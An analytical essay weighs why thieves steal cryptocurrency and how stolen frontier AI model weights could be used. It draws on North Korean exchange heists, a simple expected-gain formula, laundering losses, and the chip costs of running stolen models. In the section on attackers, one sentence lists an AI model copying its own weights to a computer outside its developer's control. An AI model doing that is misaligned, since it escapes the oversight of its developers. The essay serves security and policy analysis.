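# Motive and usability differences between stealing cryptocurrency and stealing AI model weights

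## What does the comparison between stealing cryptocurrency and stealing model weights claim?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer, so companies guard the weights of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached at the time. It is hard to estimate how often thieves will succeed in stealing them, because no case has been publicly confirmed.

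By contrast, there are many cases of theft from cryptocurrency companies. North Korean hackers have robbed them for years, and those robberies can serve as a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. The comparison is appealing because a thief can steal both assets over a network from another country.

### The two assets

Training produces a model's weights, which are numbers stored in very large files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, puts a frontier model's weights in the terabytes and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference, running the finished model to get answers, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at the time. A thief would therefore save a great deal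 by paying for inference but not training. The thief would also need the model's architecture, which is how the weights are arranged, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

Cryptocurrency holdings are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. To move coins, the holder signs the transfer with a secret number called the signing key or private key. The network checks that the signature is valid but not who made it, and no bank can reverse the payment. An exchange, which trades and stores coins for its customers, may therefore hold billions of dollars in coins that a handful of keys can move. Exchanges keep many of these keys on devices cut off from the internet and often require several people to sign a large transfer.

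A thief can get around all this without copying a key. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how attackers apparently took over the devices of several signers at the exchange Bybit and changed what the signers saw on their screens. The signers then approved the transfer of about $1.5 billion, believing it was routine. Binance, the largest exchange, also found no sign of a leaked key after losing roughly $6.36 billion in about 20 minutes in October 2026. According to Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, Binance's first findings pointed to an engineer's laptop, which the attacker may have used to reach an internal system and submit withdrawals.

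Model weights take longer to steal than cryptocurrency because the thief needs the whole file. Transferring two terabytes takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed, it takes more than 18 days, although compression can shorten a slow transfer considerably. According to RAND, large files help the defender, who has more time and more traffic in which to notice the theft.

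Unauthorised use of a model gives an intruder less than theft of its weights. Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, a commentary from a threat-intelligence company, recounts how outsiders got into Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos through a contractor's employee on the day it was announced. They could get answers from the model for as long as the access lasted, but the access did not give them a copy of it.

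### The argument from the base rate

Cryptocurrency exchanges have a strong incentive to protect their keys because a breach costs them money the same day, and the largest can afford good security staff. North Korea, a poor and heavily sanctioned country, has robbed them anyway. Recorded Future cites an international monitoring team's count of more than 40 heists between January 2024 and September 2025, or about two a month, totaling $2.8 billion. Exchanges remained vulnerable even after earlier large losses. Matthews (2026), in *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, reports that the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs attributed the Binance theft with high confidence to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that the FBI had already named for the Bybit theft.

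*From Digital Kleptocracy to Rogue Crypto-Superpower* (2026), from the North Korea publication 38 North, describes the country's early hacking campaigns, from 2000 to 2013, as noisy and technically unimpressive. The regime kept at it, and RAND cites an estimate that it puts 10 to 20 percent of its military budget, around $400 million to $800 million, into cyber operations. The richest states can spend far more.

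AI companies resemble cryptocurrency exchanges in the ways that mattered in these thefts. Their engineers work on laptops, and the companies depend on contractors and third-party software. If a poor state can reach an exchange's vault, a rich one should be able to reach an AI company's servers. So AI companies should expect to lose their weights, probably more than once.

Ladish and Heim made an early version of this argument in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, which did not rely on cryptocurrency thefts. They cited the Pegasus spyware, which cost its government customers millions of dollars, the 2020 hijacking of prominent Twitter accounts, and a break-in at the chip designer Nvidia. They suspected that teenagers were behind the last two. They concluded that a modern AI system is extremely difficult to secure against a state. The speaker in *Security*,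 a later talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly thought that the leading AI companies could not withstand a state that made them a priority target.

### Attempts and successes

The expected number of thefts in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each attempt succeeds. Twenty attempts with a 5 percent chance each produce one theft a year on average, and so do two attempts with a 50 percent chance each. RAND's scoring separates these two factors. Its experts rated how likely a single operation is to succeed, and RAND warns that many attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds.

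Small risks from individual employees can add up to a large one. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND study's lead author imagines a company that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or a little over a third.

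Cryptocurrency thefts are mainly evidence of how likely an attempt to steal model weights is to succeed. An engineer's laptop is probably about as easy to compromise at an AI company as at an exchange, whatever the intruder plans to do next. The thefts are weaker evidence of how many attempts there will be, because capable attackers choose their targets for what they hope to gain. Frequent thefts from exchanges are a reason for AI companies to check their security, but they don't show how many thieves want weights that they might not be able to sell. Motive needs a separate argument, and Ladish and Heim give states' motives their own section, citing military advantage, industrial espionage and the fear that a rival might build the most powerful systems first.

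The record of past thefts is a rough guide even to the chance of success, because victims seldom publish the attacks that failed, so outsiders cannot work out what share succeeded. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) reports that the country's best teams run only a few precisely targeted operations a year, and that two of them accounted for 76 percent of the value stolen in crypto hacks in 2026 through April. That suggests a high success rate for those teams, but it is weak evidence about the less practised crews behind smaller heists. 38 North thinks the regime may be training more people so that it can run several campaigns at once.

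Exchanges and AI companies also differ in what they have to leave accessible. An exchange signs withdrawals all day, so its running systems need access to some of its signing power, and a thief needs that power only for minutes. An AI company has to keep its model running too, but most of its staff and customers never need to read the weights directly. RAND therefore considers weights easier to protect than many other secrets, if the company puts them behind interfaces that resist copying. I would not rely on this too heavily, because not every company has taken the precautions it describes.

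Motive also affects the chance of success, because a state that badly wants something will spend more on each attempt. RAND's scores partly reflect this, since they include the attacker's willingness to go ahead given the costs and the risk.

### What a thief expects to gain

A simple sum sets out the motive:

Expected gain = p(V − U) − A − qR

The table defines each term and gives invented numbers, in millions of dollars, for two thefts. In both, what is stolen has a face value of $100 million, which is the market price of the coins in one case and the cost of training the model in the other.

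| Term | Meaning | Coins | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the theft succeeds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V | Value of the haul to this thief | 80 | 50 |
| U | Cost of use: spending after the theft before the haul yields anything | 10 | 20 |
| A | Cost of the attack | 10 | 10 |
| q | Chance that someone identifies the thief | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R | Cost to the thief of the response | 10 | 30 |

For the coins, the sum is 0.5 × (80 − 10) − 10 − 0.9 × 10, a gain of 16. For the weights, it is 0.5 × (50 − 20) − 10 − 0.5 × 30, a loss of 10. Only the coin thief has a reason to try, even though both thieves are equally good at breaking in and the attempt costs them the same.

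Whether stealing the weights is worthwhile depends heavily on who the thief is. With the other numbers unchanged, the theft breaks even when V, the weights' value to the thief, reaches 70. A government that wanted the model for its own intelligence service and valued it at 150 would expect to gain 40.

The comparison claims four differences between the two thefts, which affect these terms. Liquidity is how quickly, and at how small a loss, a thief can turn what was stolen into spendable money. It affects V because coins have a market price at every hour of the day and weights have none. U is the cost of use. A coin thief has to pay for laundering, which means moving the funds so that nobody can trace or seize them, while a weight thief has to find computing power and people who can run the model. The response to the theft is represented by q and R, and the comparison claims that a government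 might punish the theft of a frontier model more severely than it has punished the robbery of an exchange.

The last of the four is the number of buyers, which overlaps with liquidity. It matters separately because a seller with only three possible customers must approach them, and any of them may talk, so having few buyers raises q as well as lowering V. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of motives that Banerjee says was written hastily, Banerjee guesses that some states might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model. But Banerjee expects only countries racing to build the most advanced AI to buy, and doubts they would pay that much if open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind.

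The sum is crude because it assumes that identification is equally likely whether the theft succeeds or fails, and it puts a dollar figure on things that governments do not price in dollars. RAND also points out that a state which already has its tools and staff pays far less for one more operation than the full cost of building them, so the cost of the attack, A, may be small for the attackers who worry AI companies most.

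### Who the attackers are

In this comparison, the thief is a person or an organisation. Banerjee also lists the model itself, which might copy its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. Such a model would not need a buyer, and North Korea's record of stealing from cryptocurrency exchanges does not show how often a model would try to copy itself.

RAND sorts attacks into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The definitions below are shortened from those reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

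| Tier | Type of operation | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year, with state resources | $10 million |
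| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, with state resources | $1 billion |

The tiers describe operations, so one country can appear in several. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that OC4 is the highest tier most countries can reach. He also said that attackers in the lower tiers usually want money or amusement, whereas the state groups in the upper tiers have goals such as taking down a power grid or stealing commercial secrets.

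North Korea doesn't fit this pattern well, because it has a state's resources but steals cryptocurrency for money, as criminals do. The $1.5 billion taken from Bybit was 150 times the upper budget of an OC4 operation. Ignoring laundering losses and any punishment, an attack with that budget would have been worth trying even with a chance of success below 1 percent.

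## How much of a cryptocurrency theft becomes spendable money?

The $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit was worth that much to North Korea only if the country could spend all of it. Other companies may freeze part of a haul, launderers take a cut, and the price of the remaining coins can fall before anyone sells them. How close stolen coins are to money depends on how much the thief has left after these losses.

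### The scale of the thefts

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts about $12.8 billion in thefts by North Korea across 100 incidents since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. In the first ten months of 2026, North Korea accounted for 85 percent of the value stolen in crypto hacks worldwide, up from 7 percent in 2020.

Five thefts, from Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin, make up $9.1 billion, or 71 percent, of the total. Binance alone accounts for half. The other 95 incidents average about $39 million each, so a typical North Korean theft is far smaller than the ones that make the news, and the country's takings vary widely from year to year.

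TRM Labs sells tracing services, as do Elliptic and Chainalysis, whose figures appear below. All three have a commercial interest in showing that crypto crime is large and that they can trace it. Their figures for the movement of coins are still fairly trustworthy, because competitors can check them against public blockchains. Attribution, meaning establishing who carried out a theft well enough to act on it, is harder to check because a blockchain doesn't record who owns a wallet.

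Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* quotes the FBI's statement that North Korea was responsible for the Binance theft, so the attribution doesn't rest on these firms alone. North Korea denies it, according to *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters story in AsiaOne. No court has convicted anyone of the theft.

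### Twenty minutes at Binance

The theft took place on October 29, 2026. Radcliffe, citing TRM Labs, reports that the thieves prepared for about 36 hours and tested their code on a small scale four hours before the main theft. Five Binance wallets then sent them 233 million XRP, a widely traded coin, in four minutes. The thieves next took 18,270 bitcoin and 612.7 million USDT, a token worth about a dollar. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* describes withdrawals on ten blockchains.

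Binance could suspend ordinary withdrawals, but according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026), the attackers had also set up permissions on the blockchain, which kept working until Binance revoked them.

Whether the stolen funds could be frozen depended mainly on which coins the thieves had taken. USDT is a stablecoin, a token tied to a currency such as the dollar, and the company that issues a stablecoin can usually freeze it in any wallet. Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, have no issuer that could freeze them. However, some networks have a body with emergency powers. The Security Council of the Arbitrum network, for example, joined the stablecoin issuers in freezing part of the Binance haul.

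TRM Labs gave the figures below the day after the theft, except for the last row, which is its total minus the other two figures.

| Position on October 30, 2026 | $ billion | Share of haul |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2.7 | 42% |
| Held by the thieves in coins with no issuer | 2.4 | 38% |
| Remainder | 1.26 | 20% |

The remainder is hard to account for. The thieves probably lost some value by swapping coins in a hurry, and they may have moved some coins on before anyone counted them. Three weeks later, about $1.16 billion was still missing from the count. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports $2.85 billion frozen and $2.35 billion in wallets linked to the attack. By then the launderers had sent some of the money through services that hide its origin, so part of the remainder may still reach North Korea. The estimates below exclude the whole remainder, which makes them conservative.

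### How quickly the freezes came

Most of the freezing happened within a day. In her first report on the theft, which she summarises in *It's always North Korea* (2026), White put the amount frozen at about $2.4 billion. TRM Labs put it at nearly $2.7 billion on October 30. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gives a total of over $2.9 billion frozen, seized or returned as of November 23. More than three weeks of further work by investigators and companies therefore added only about $0.2 billion.

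This suggests that how much the thieves keep depends largely on what they do in the first few hours. The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze it for as long as they hold it. Once they swap it for ether or bitcoin, the issuer can't freeze the new coins, but an exchange can still refuse them or freeze an account that receives them.

Freezing coins doesn't return them to the victim. The Justice Department has asked a court for about $1.17 billion of the stolen assets, but Bureaucracy Times points out that these were already under restraint, so they don't add to the $2.9 billion. A stablecoin issuer has agreed to create replacement tokens if the prosecutors win. The first repayment Binance announced came on December 2. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) reports that BitGo, which issues the stablecoin USD1, used its control over the token to move about $27.8 million from a hacker-linked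 wallet to Binance. This was 0.4 percent of the amount stolen.

The slow repayment matters a great deal to Binance but hardly affects the thieves, who cannot spend frozen coins whether or not the owner gets them back. An estimate of the thieves' income should therefore exclude the 42 to 46 percent, depending on the date, that others froze or seized.

A quick intervention can greatly reduce how much a thief gets away with. In an earlier theft, in 2022, a hacker created 2 million BNB, a coin associated with Binance, worth around $570 million. Radcliffe writes that Binance stepped in but that the attacker still took over $100 million, a little under a fifth of the total.

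### From coins to cash

Launderers usually begin by swapping any tokens an issuer could freeze for coins that have no issuer. The FBI saw the Binance thieves converting their haul mainly into ether. Launderers then move the money between blockchains, which makes it harder to follow, and may pass it through services that combine many people's coins. Finally, they need someone to pay them in ordinary currency, often an over-the-counter broker, who trades directly with customers instead of through an exchange's public market.

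The thieves did not rush to launder their largest holdings. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports Elliptic's finding that by November 7, nine days after the theft, they had turned about $175 million of the haul into roughly 2,300 bitcoin. They had not moved any of the bitcoin they had stolen directly, or most of their ether. Elliptic's figures imply a price of about $76,000 per bitcoin, so the 18,270 bitcoin taken from Binance were worth about $1.4 billion, probably more than half of what the thieves still held.

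The laundering sped up later in November. On November 22, Radar Digital cited Elliptic's estimate that $149 million in bitcoin had gone into coinjoins, which combine several people's payments into one transaction, making it hard to tell whose coins went where. Five days later, AsiaOne gave Elliptic's figure as $342 million. Chainalysis and Elliptic also estimated that more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, a service that swaps coins across blockchains without checking its customers' identities. Elliptic warned that the THORChain figure could count some money more than once. Some of that money probably also went through a coinjoin, so adding the two figures would overstate the total.

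A month after the theft, the launderers had swapped at most about a tenth of the haul through THORChain and mixed about a twentieth. Elliptic said that they would still have to go through other services, such as a broker, to turn even the mixed coins into cash. Ari Redbord, head of policy at TRM Labs, told Reuters that the whole process could take months or even years.

Billions of dollars' worth of bitcoin and ether trade every day, so anyone with ordinary coins could sell $100 million of them quickly at close to the market price. The coins stolen from Binance are harder to sell because the FBI has published the addresses of the wallets that received them and asked companies to block those addresses. A law-abiding exchange will refuse the coins, so the thieves have to disguise them first or sell to someone who doesn't mind where they came from.

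Swapping costs very little. TRM Labs estimated that THORChain earned up to $1 million in fees from the Binance money. On $600 million of swaps, that would be less than 0.2 percent, although the launderers may also have received worse prices on large trades.

Brokers probably take much more, but their terms are private and a blockchain records only the coins they receive. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2022 that in some cases North Korea had ended up with only a third of the value it stole. That is a rough figure from a time when the thefts were smaller, and brokers' terms may have changed since. It is still a reason not to treat the market price of stolen coins as the thief's income.

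### Bybit and the price of ether

The thieves who robbed Bybit on February 21, 2025 took almost entirely ether and tokens they could readily exchange for it, so there were few stablecoins to freeze. On March 4, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, put the loss at about $1.4 billion, or around 500,000 ether, and said that companies had frozen 3 percent of it. In late April, he reported that they had frozen just under 4 percent and that investigators had lost track of about 28 percent.

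The launderers were also much faster than those who handled the Binance money. By Zhou's count, they converted 83 percent of the ether into bitcoin within 11 days. They still had to exchange the bitcoin for cash, and investigators could still follow most of it, but no issuer could freeze it, and bitcoin was the most widely traded cryptocurrency.

The thieves sold while the price of ether was falling. Zhou's first figures imply a price of about $2,800 per ether at the time of the theft. He valued the 417,348 ether that the thieves had converted by March 4 at about $1 billion, or roughly $2,400 each. If that is close to what they received, the fall in price cost them about 14 percent. A thief who had waited until early April would have lost far more, because ether fell below $1,500, about half its price on the day of the theft.

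Waiting longer would have brought in more money, since ether passed $4,500 in August. Price risk therefore makes the income from a theft uncertain, but not necessarily smaller. This risk matters more to a thief who needs the money by a certain date. A state that can wait may choose when to sell, though until then it has to keep the coins safe and do without whatever it wanted to buy.

### What a heavy discount leaves

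A short formula combines these losses:

Cash = H × (1 − f) × m × (1 − d)

H is the value of the haul when stolen, and f is the share that the thief loses to freezes. The ratio m is the price at sale divided by the price at the time of the theft. The discount d covers fees and the brokers' cut. The result corresponds to V − U in the calculation of the thief's expected gain.

The table applies the formula to both thefts. The Binance calculation starts from the $2.4 billion the thieves held in coins with no issuer and treats everything else as lost. The Bybit calculation starts from $1.5 billion and subtracts 4 percent for freezes. The prices and discounts are assumptions, although the middle row uses the 14 percent fall in ether and the think tank's estimate that North Korea sometimes kept a third. That estimate may already allow for freezes and falling prices, which would make the middle row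 too low.

| Assumption | Cash from Binance | Cash from Bybit |
|---|---|---|
| Price unchanged, 10% discount | $2.16 billion (34% of haul) | $1.30 billion (86%) |
| Price falls 14%, thief keeps a third | $690 million (11%) | $410 million (28%) |
| Price halves, thief keeps a fifth | $240 million (4%) | $140 million (10%) |

The Binance haul was more than four times as large as Bybit's but would bring in less than twice as much cash on the same assumptions. How much cash a theft yields therefore depends on which coins the thief took as well as on their total value. A thief may lose most of a haul that is mainly stablecoins if the issuers act quickly, but may keep nearly all of one that is almost entirely ether until the brokers take their share.

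Delay reduces these amounts a little further. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, money that arrives in two years is worth about 17 percent less than money today. A country under sanctions cannot easily borrow, so its loss from waiting may be larger.

Even so, the worst row would leave a large profit. The $240 million left from Binance is 24 times RAND's $10 million upper budget for an OC4 operation. The middle row's $690 million would pay for most of a year of North Korea's entire cyber programme, which costs $800 million on the highest estimate RAND cites. The theft would have covered the cost of an OC4 operation if North Korea had turned 0.16 percent of the haul into cash.

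North Korea's poverty makes what remains even more valuable. AsiaOne puts the Binance haul at around a sixth of the country's estimated annual economic output. On that basis, the $690 million from one operation is nearly 2 percent of annual output. Redbord told Reuters that the thieves "don't have to get a lot off" for the theft to be worthwhile.

So stolen cryptocurrency is only moderately liquid. An honest holder could sell the same coins in minutes for nearly their full price, while a thief may wait months and end up with a third of that or less. But the thief can sell the coins in small batches, and each batch brings in money. The Binance coins that escaped being frozen were no less useful because 42 percent of the haul was lost, whereas a thief with only 58 percent of a model's weights could not run the model.

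### Using the money

Laundering stolen cryptocurrency takes skill. An FBI official quoted by the Justice Department said North Korea depends on sophisticated techniques to turn it into usable funds. But thieves can reuse their skills and contacts from one theft to the next, and they can pay brokers to do part of the work. North Korea has had 100 thefts since 2017 in which to develop its skills.

Once North Korea has the cash, it needs no further expertise to benefit from the theft. According to The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say* (2026), stolen cryptocurrency helps fund the country's weapons programmes and other military aims. The officials who run those programmes already know what they want to buy. Sanctions make them pay more and rely on middlemen, but that would be true whatever the source of the money. If a supplier accepts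 cryptocurrency, they can skip the last step of converting it to cash.

Foreign currency is also useful to every part of the government. If the weapons programmes have enough, the regime can spend the rest on fuel or food, or save it. The people who spend it don't need to know anything about blockchains, whereas stolen weights are of no use to a government until someone there can run the model and has work for it.

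## What does a thief need before stolen weights are of any use?

Chips and skilled staff make up most of the cost of using stolen weights, and the thief has to find the money for them before the model has done any useful work. A cryptocurrency thief, by contrast, pays for laundering by giving a broker a cut of the stolen coins.

### Fitting the model into memory

To run a stolen model, a thief needs chips with enough fast memory to hold all the weights, because the chips read them at great speed to generate each token. The memory required is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) multiplied by the bytes that store each one. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1 TB. That just fits on a common type of server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. The remaining 128 GB has to hold the text that the model is working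 on. At two bytes per parameter, the thief would need two of these servers, and at half a byte, the model would fit on four of the chips.

Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so the hardware needed to run one has to be estimated from large open-weight models. Mistral, a French AI company, published the weights of its trillion-parameter model Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) says the model requires an eight-chip server with more than 1 TB of chip memory, which matches the calculation above.

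Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a more demanding stand-in. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and describes it as close to the leading closed models. According to the chip-rental company Lambda, Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of those parameters for each token. This greatly reduces the computation required but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

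The file is 1.56 TB. According to Runpod, another rental company, most of the parameters take up half a byte each, which alone would give 1.4 TB, but Moonshot stored the parameters in some parts of the model at two bytes each. The table shows how much memory several sets of Nvidia chips would have left after loading the file.

| Chips | Total memory | Left after loading Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | None (25 GB too small) |
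| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |
| 16 H200 | 2,256 GB | 695 GB |
| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | 999 GB |

The software that runs the model uses some of the memory left after the weights are loaded. One user reported on Moonshot AI's page for the model that loading it onto 16 H200 chips left room for about 309,000 tokens of working text, enough for three long programming jobs of 100,000 tokens each.

Spheron, which also rents out chips, charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300 chips and $70.40 for 32 H100s on November 12, 2026. These were spot prices, for machines that the provider can take back at short notice, so steady use would cost somewhat more. Hyperstack put the cost of 32 H100s at $64 an hour. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and it is not on the official list of chips for Kimi K3, but Hyperstack got the model running on it. A thief who cannot get the newest chips may therefore manage with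 a larger number of old ones.

Renting eight B300s for a year at Spheron's price costs about $472,000, less than a twentieth of the $10 million upper budget RAND gives for an OC4 operation. A thief may prefer to own the chips, since renting means putting the stolen file on someone else's machines. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, estimates that one large Chinese site cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. At that rate, owning the equivalent of eight B300s would cost roughly $1.6 million, including their share of the building.

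Training a model takes far more chips than running it. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral used 4,000 chips for roughly two months, 500 times as many chips as the finished model needs. At Spheron's B300 price of $6.74 per chip per hour, renting them for that long would cost about $39 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments.

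A frontier company's best model may be larger than Kimi K3. If it had 10 trillion parameters at one byte each, holding it would take 35 B300s, or five full servers, at around $2.4 million a year. That is still cheap for a state, or for a criminal group that has carried out one large cryptocurrency theft.

### From one team to a public service

Beyond this minimum, the number of chips a thief needs depends on how many requests the model must handle at once. Lambda tested Kimi K3 on 16 B200 chips with 32 requests running together. The chips produced 298 tokens per second in total, about nine per request. The set-up was fairly plain and handled two requests per chip. In NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*, which used an earlier Moonshot model, a full set of software improvements roughly tripled each chip's output. If the same gain applied to Kimi K3, a skilled operator could run about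 six requests per chip.

If each chip handles two to six requests at once, a server with eight B300s could handle 16 to 48. That would serve a team of analysts or programmers, or a few dozen agents, which are programs that use a model to work through a long task on their own. Running 5,000 agents at once would take 830 to 2,500 chips and cost $49 million to $148 million a year.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, illustrates the scale of a public service. According to a headline in 第一财经's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), its agent product has 1.54 million daily users and handles 92 trillion tokens a day, or about 60 million per user. Agents use so many tokens because they send the whole record of a job back to the model at every step. The chips can keep the results for text they have already processed, a technique called caching, so most of these tokens need little new computation.

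SemiAnalysis's *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured 6,083 tokens per second per chip on this kind of work, at $0.10 per million tokens. That speed probably counts both input and output tokens, since it is far higher than Lambda's. At that rate, processing 92 trillion tokens a day would take about 175,000 chips. This would cost $3.4 billion a year at SemiAnalysis's price and $10.3 billion at Spheron's.

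| Use | B300 chips | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One team, 16 to 48 requests at once | 8 | $0.5 million |
| 5,000 agents at once | 830 to 2,500 | $49 million to $148 million |
| Public service, 92 trillion tokens a day | 175,000 | $3.4 billion to $10.3 billion |

These are rough estimates. The middle row applies a result from B200 chips to B300s, and the last row assumes that DeepSeek and SemiAnalysis count tokens the same way. The last row also spreads the work evenly over the day, whereas a real service needs spare chips for busy hours, but a large customer would get a discount. The differences between the rows are much larger than any of these errors, because the public service needs more than 20,000 times as many chips as the team.

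The $20 million cost of use in the earlier example falls between the first two rows. That figure is too high an estimate for a thief who wants a model for one team, and much too low for one who wants to compete with the company that trained it. Such a competitor would avoid the one-time cost of training but would still pay billions of dollars a year for chips, as an honest company would.

### Stolen weights and the price of thinking

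An AI model can often answer a hard question better if it uses more computing power, for example by reasoning at length before it replies. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this makes stolen weights less valuable. If a developer improves performance mainly by spending more on inference (running the model), a thief who has the weights must also pay for that inference to get the same performance.

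Ord uses a rule of thumb in which using ten times as much computing power for inference improves a model about as much as using five times as much for training. By this rule, a hundredfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a 25-fold increase in training.

In Ord's scenario, training stays at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 while inference grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, the $78 million that RAND cites for GPT-4 would fall to around $5 million in two years. The thief would still have to pay for all the extra inference, which would cost much more than the training at the scale on which companies use leading models.

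The scale of use matters a great deal here. Suppose that training costs T, that each task costs c in inference, and that the thief wants to do n tasks. An honest developer pays T + nc, while the thief avoids paying T. The share of the cost that the theft saves is

T / (T + nc)

The table works this out for a model that cost $100 million to train.

| Number of tasks | Saved at $1 per task | Saved at $100 per task |
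|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% |
| 100 million | 50% | 1% |

A hundredfold rise in the cost of inference nearly eliminates the saving for the thief with 100 million tasks, but makes almost no difference to the thief with 10,000 tasks. An intelligence service that wants to search a few important programs for security flaws is closer to the thief with fewer tasks, so Ord's argument gives it little reason not to steal the weights.

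Ord's essay notes that a user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount of inference on a hard mathematics problem without spending more on anything else, and that someone might use an even larger multiple for a few important tasks. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 100,000 times as much inference costs $1,000, and a thousand such answers cost $1 million. Ord adds that with many methods, more computing power eventually stops helping until researchers improve the method. A thief may therefore need the developer's methods as well as its weights, although some of the ability to reason for a long time comes from training and is already in the weights.

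The argument also depends on how developers use inference. They can have a model think for a long time to produce good training material, then train a new model to give similar answers more quickly. A thief who steals the new weights gets the benefit of that thinking without having to run that inference. Ord accepts that the effects are more ambiguous in this case. Training has also kept growing. Spheron notes that Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as Moonshot's previous generation.

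RAND's Nevo took the opposite view in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, calling the computing power for inference "negligible" beside the cost of producing the weights. The interview appeared in August 2024, just before OpenAI announced o1, the reasoning model that prompted Ord's essay. Since then, agents have increased the number of tokens per task, but each token has become cheaper. RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, is 50 times SemiAnalysis's price for Kimi K3, although caching explains part of the difference. At SemiAnalysis's price, the 60 million tokens that an average user of DeepSeek's agents uses in a day would cost about $6.

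Nevo is therefore right about a thief who wants the model for a small, valuable task, while Ord is right about one who wants to use it across a whole economy.

### China's limited supply of chips

China is the clearest example of a strategic state, meaning one that would steal weights for its own military, intelligence or industrial use. It has skilled AI companies, but American export controls restrict its access to the best chips.

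*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chip designer Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much electricity the computers inside could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times that capacity.

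Horinger is nonetheless large compared with what a thief needs. Cottier and Bye count a B300 as about 2.5 H100s, so the server for one team equals 20 H100s and would use 0.02 percent of the site's capacity. The 5,000 agents would use between 3 and 8 percent. But a public service on DeepSeek's scale would need more than five Horingers. The 910C is Huawei's main AI chip in these estimates, and such a service would need nearly two-thirds of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026. These comparisons cover only raw computing speed, and a chip with less memory would do worse than these figures suggest.

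The shortage will probably last. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A fuller analysis by Epoch AI, which published both estimates, finds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can make. Running a stolen model would therefore mean taking chips away from other uses.

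Chinese companies have also used foreign chips over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, put this remote capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, 12 times the size of Horinger. It forecast growth to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

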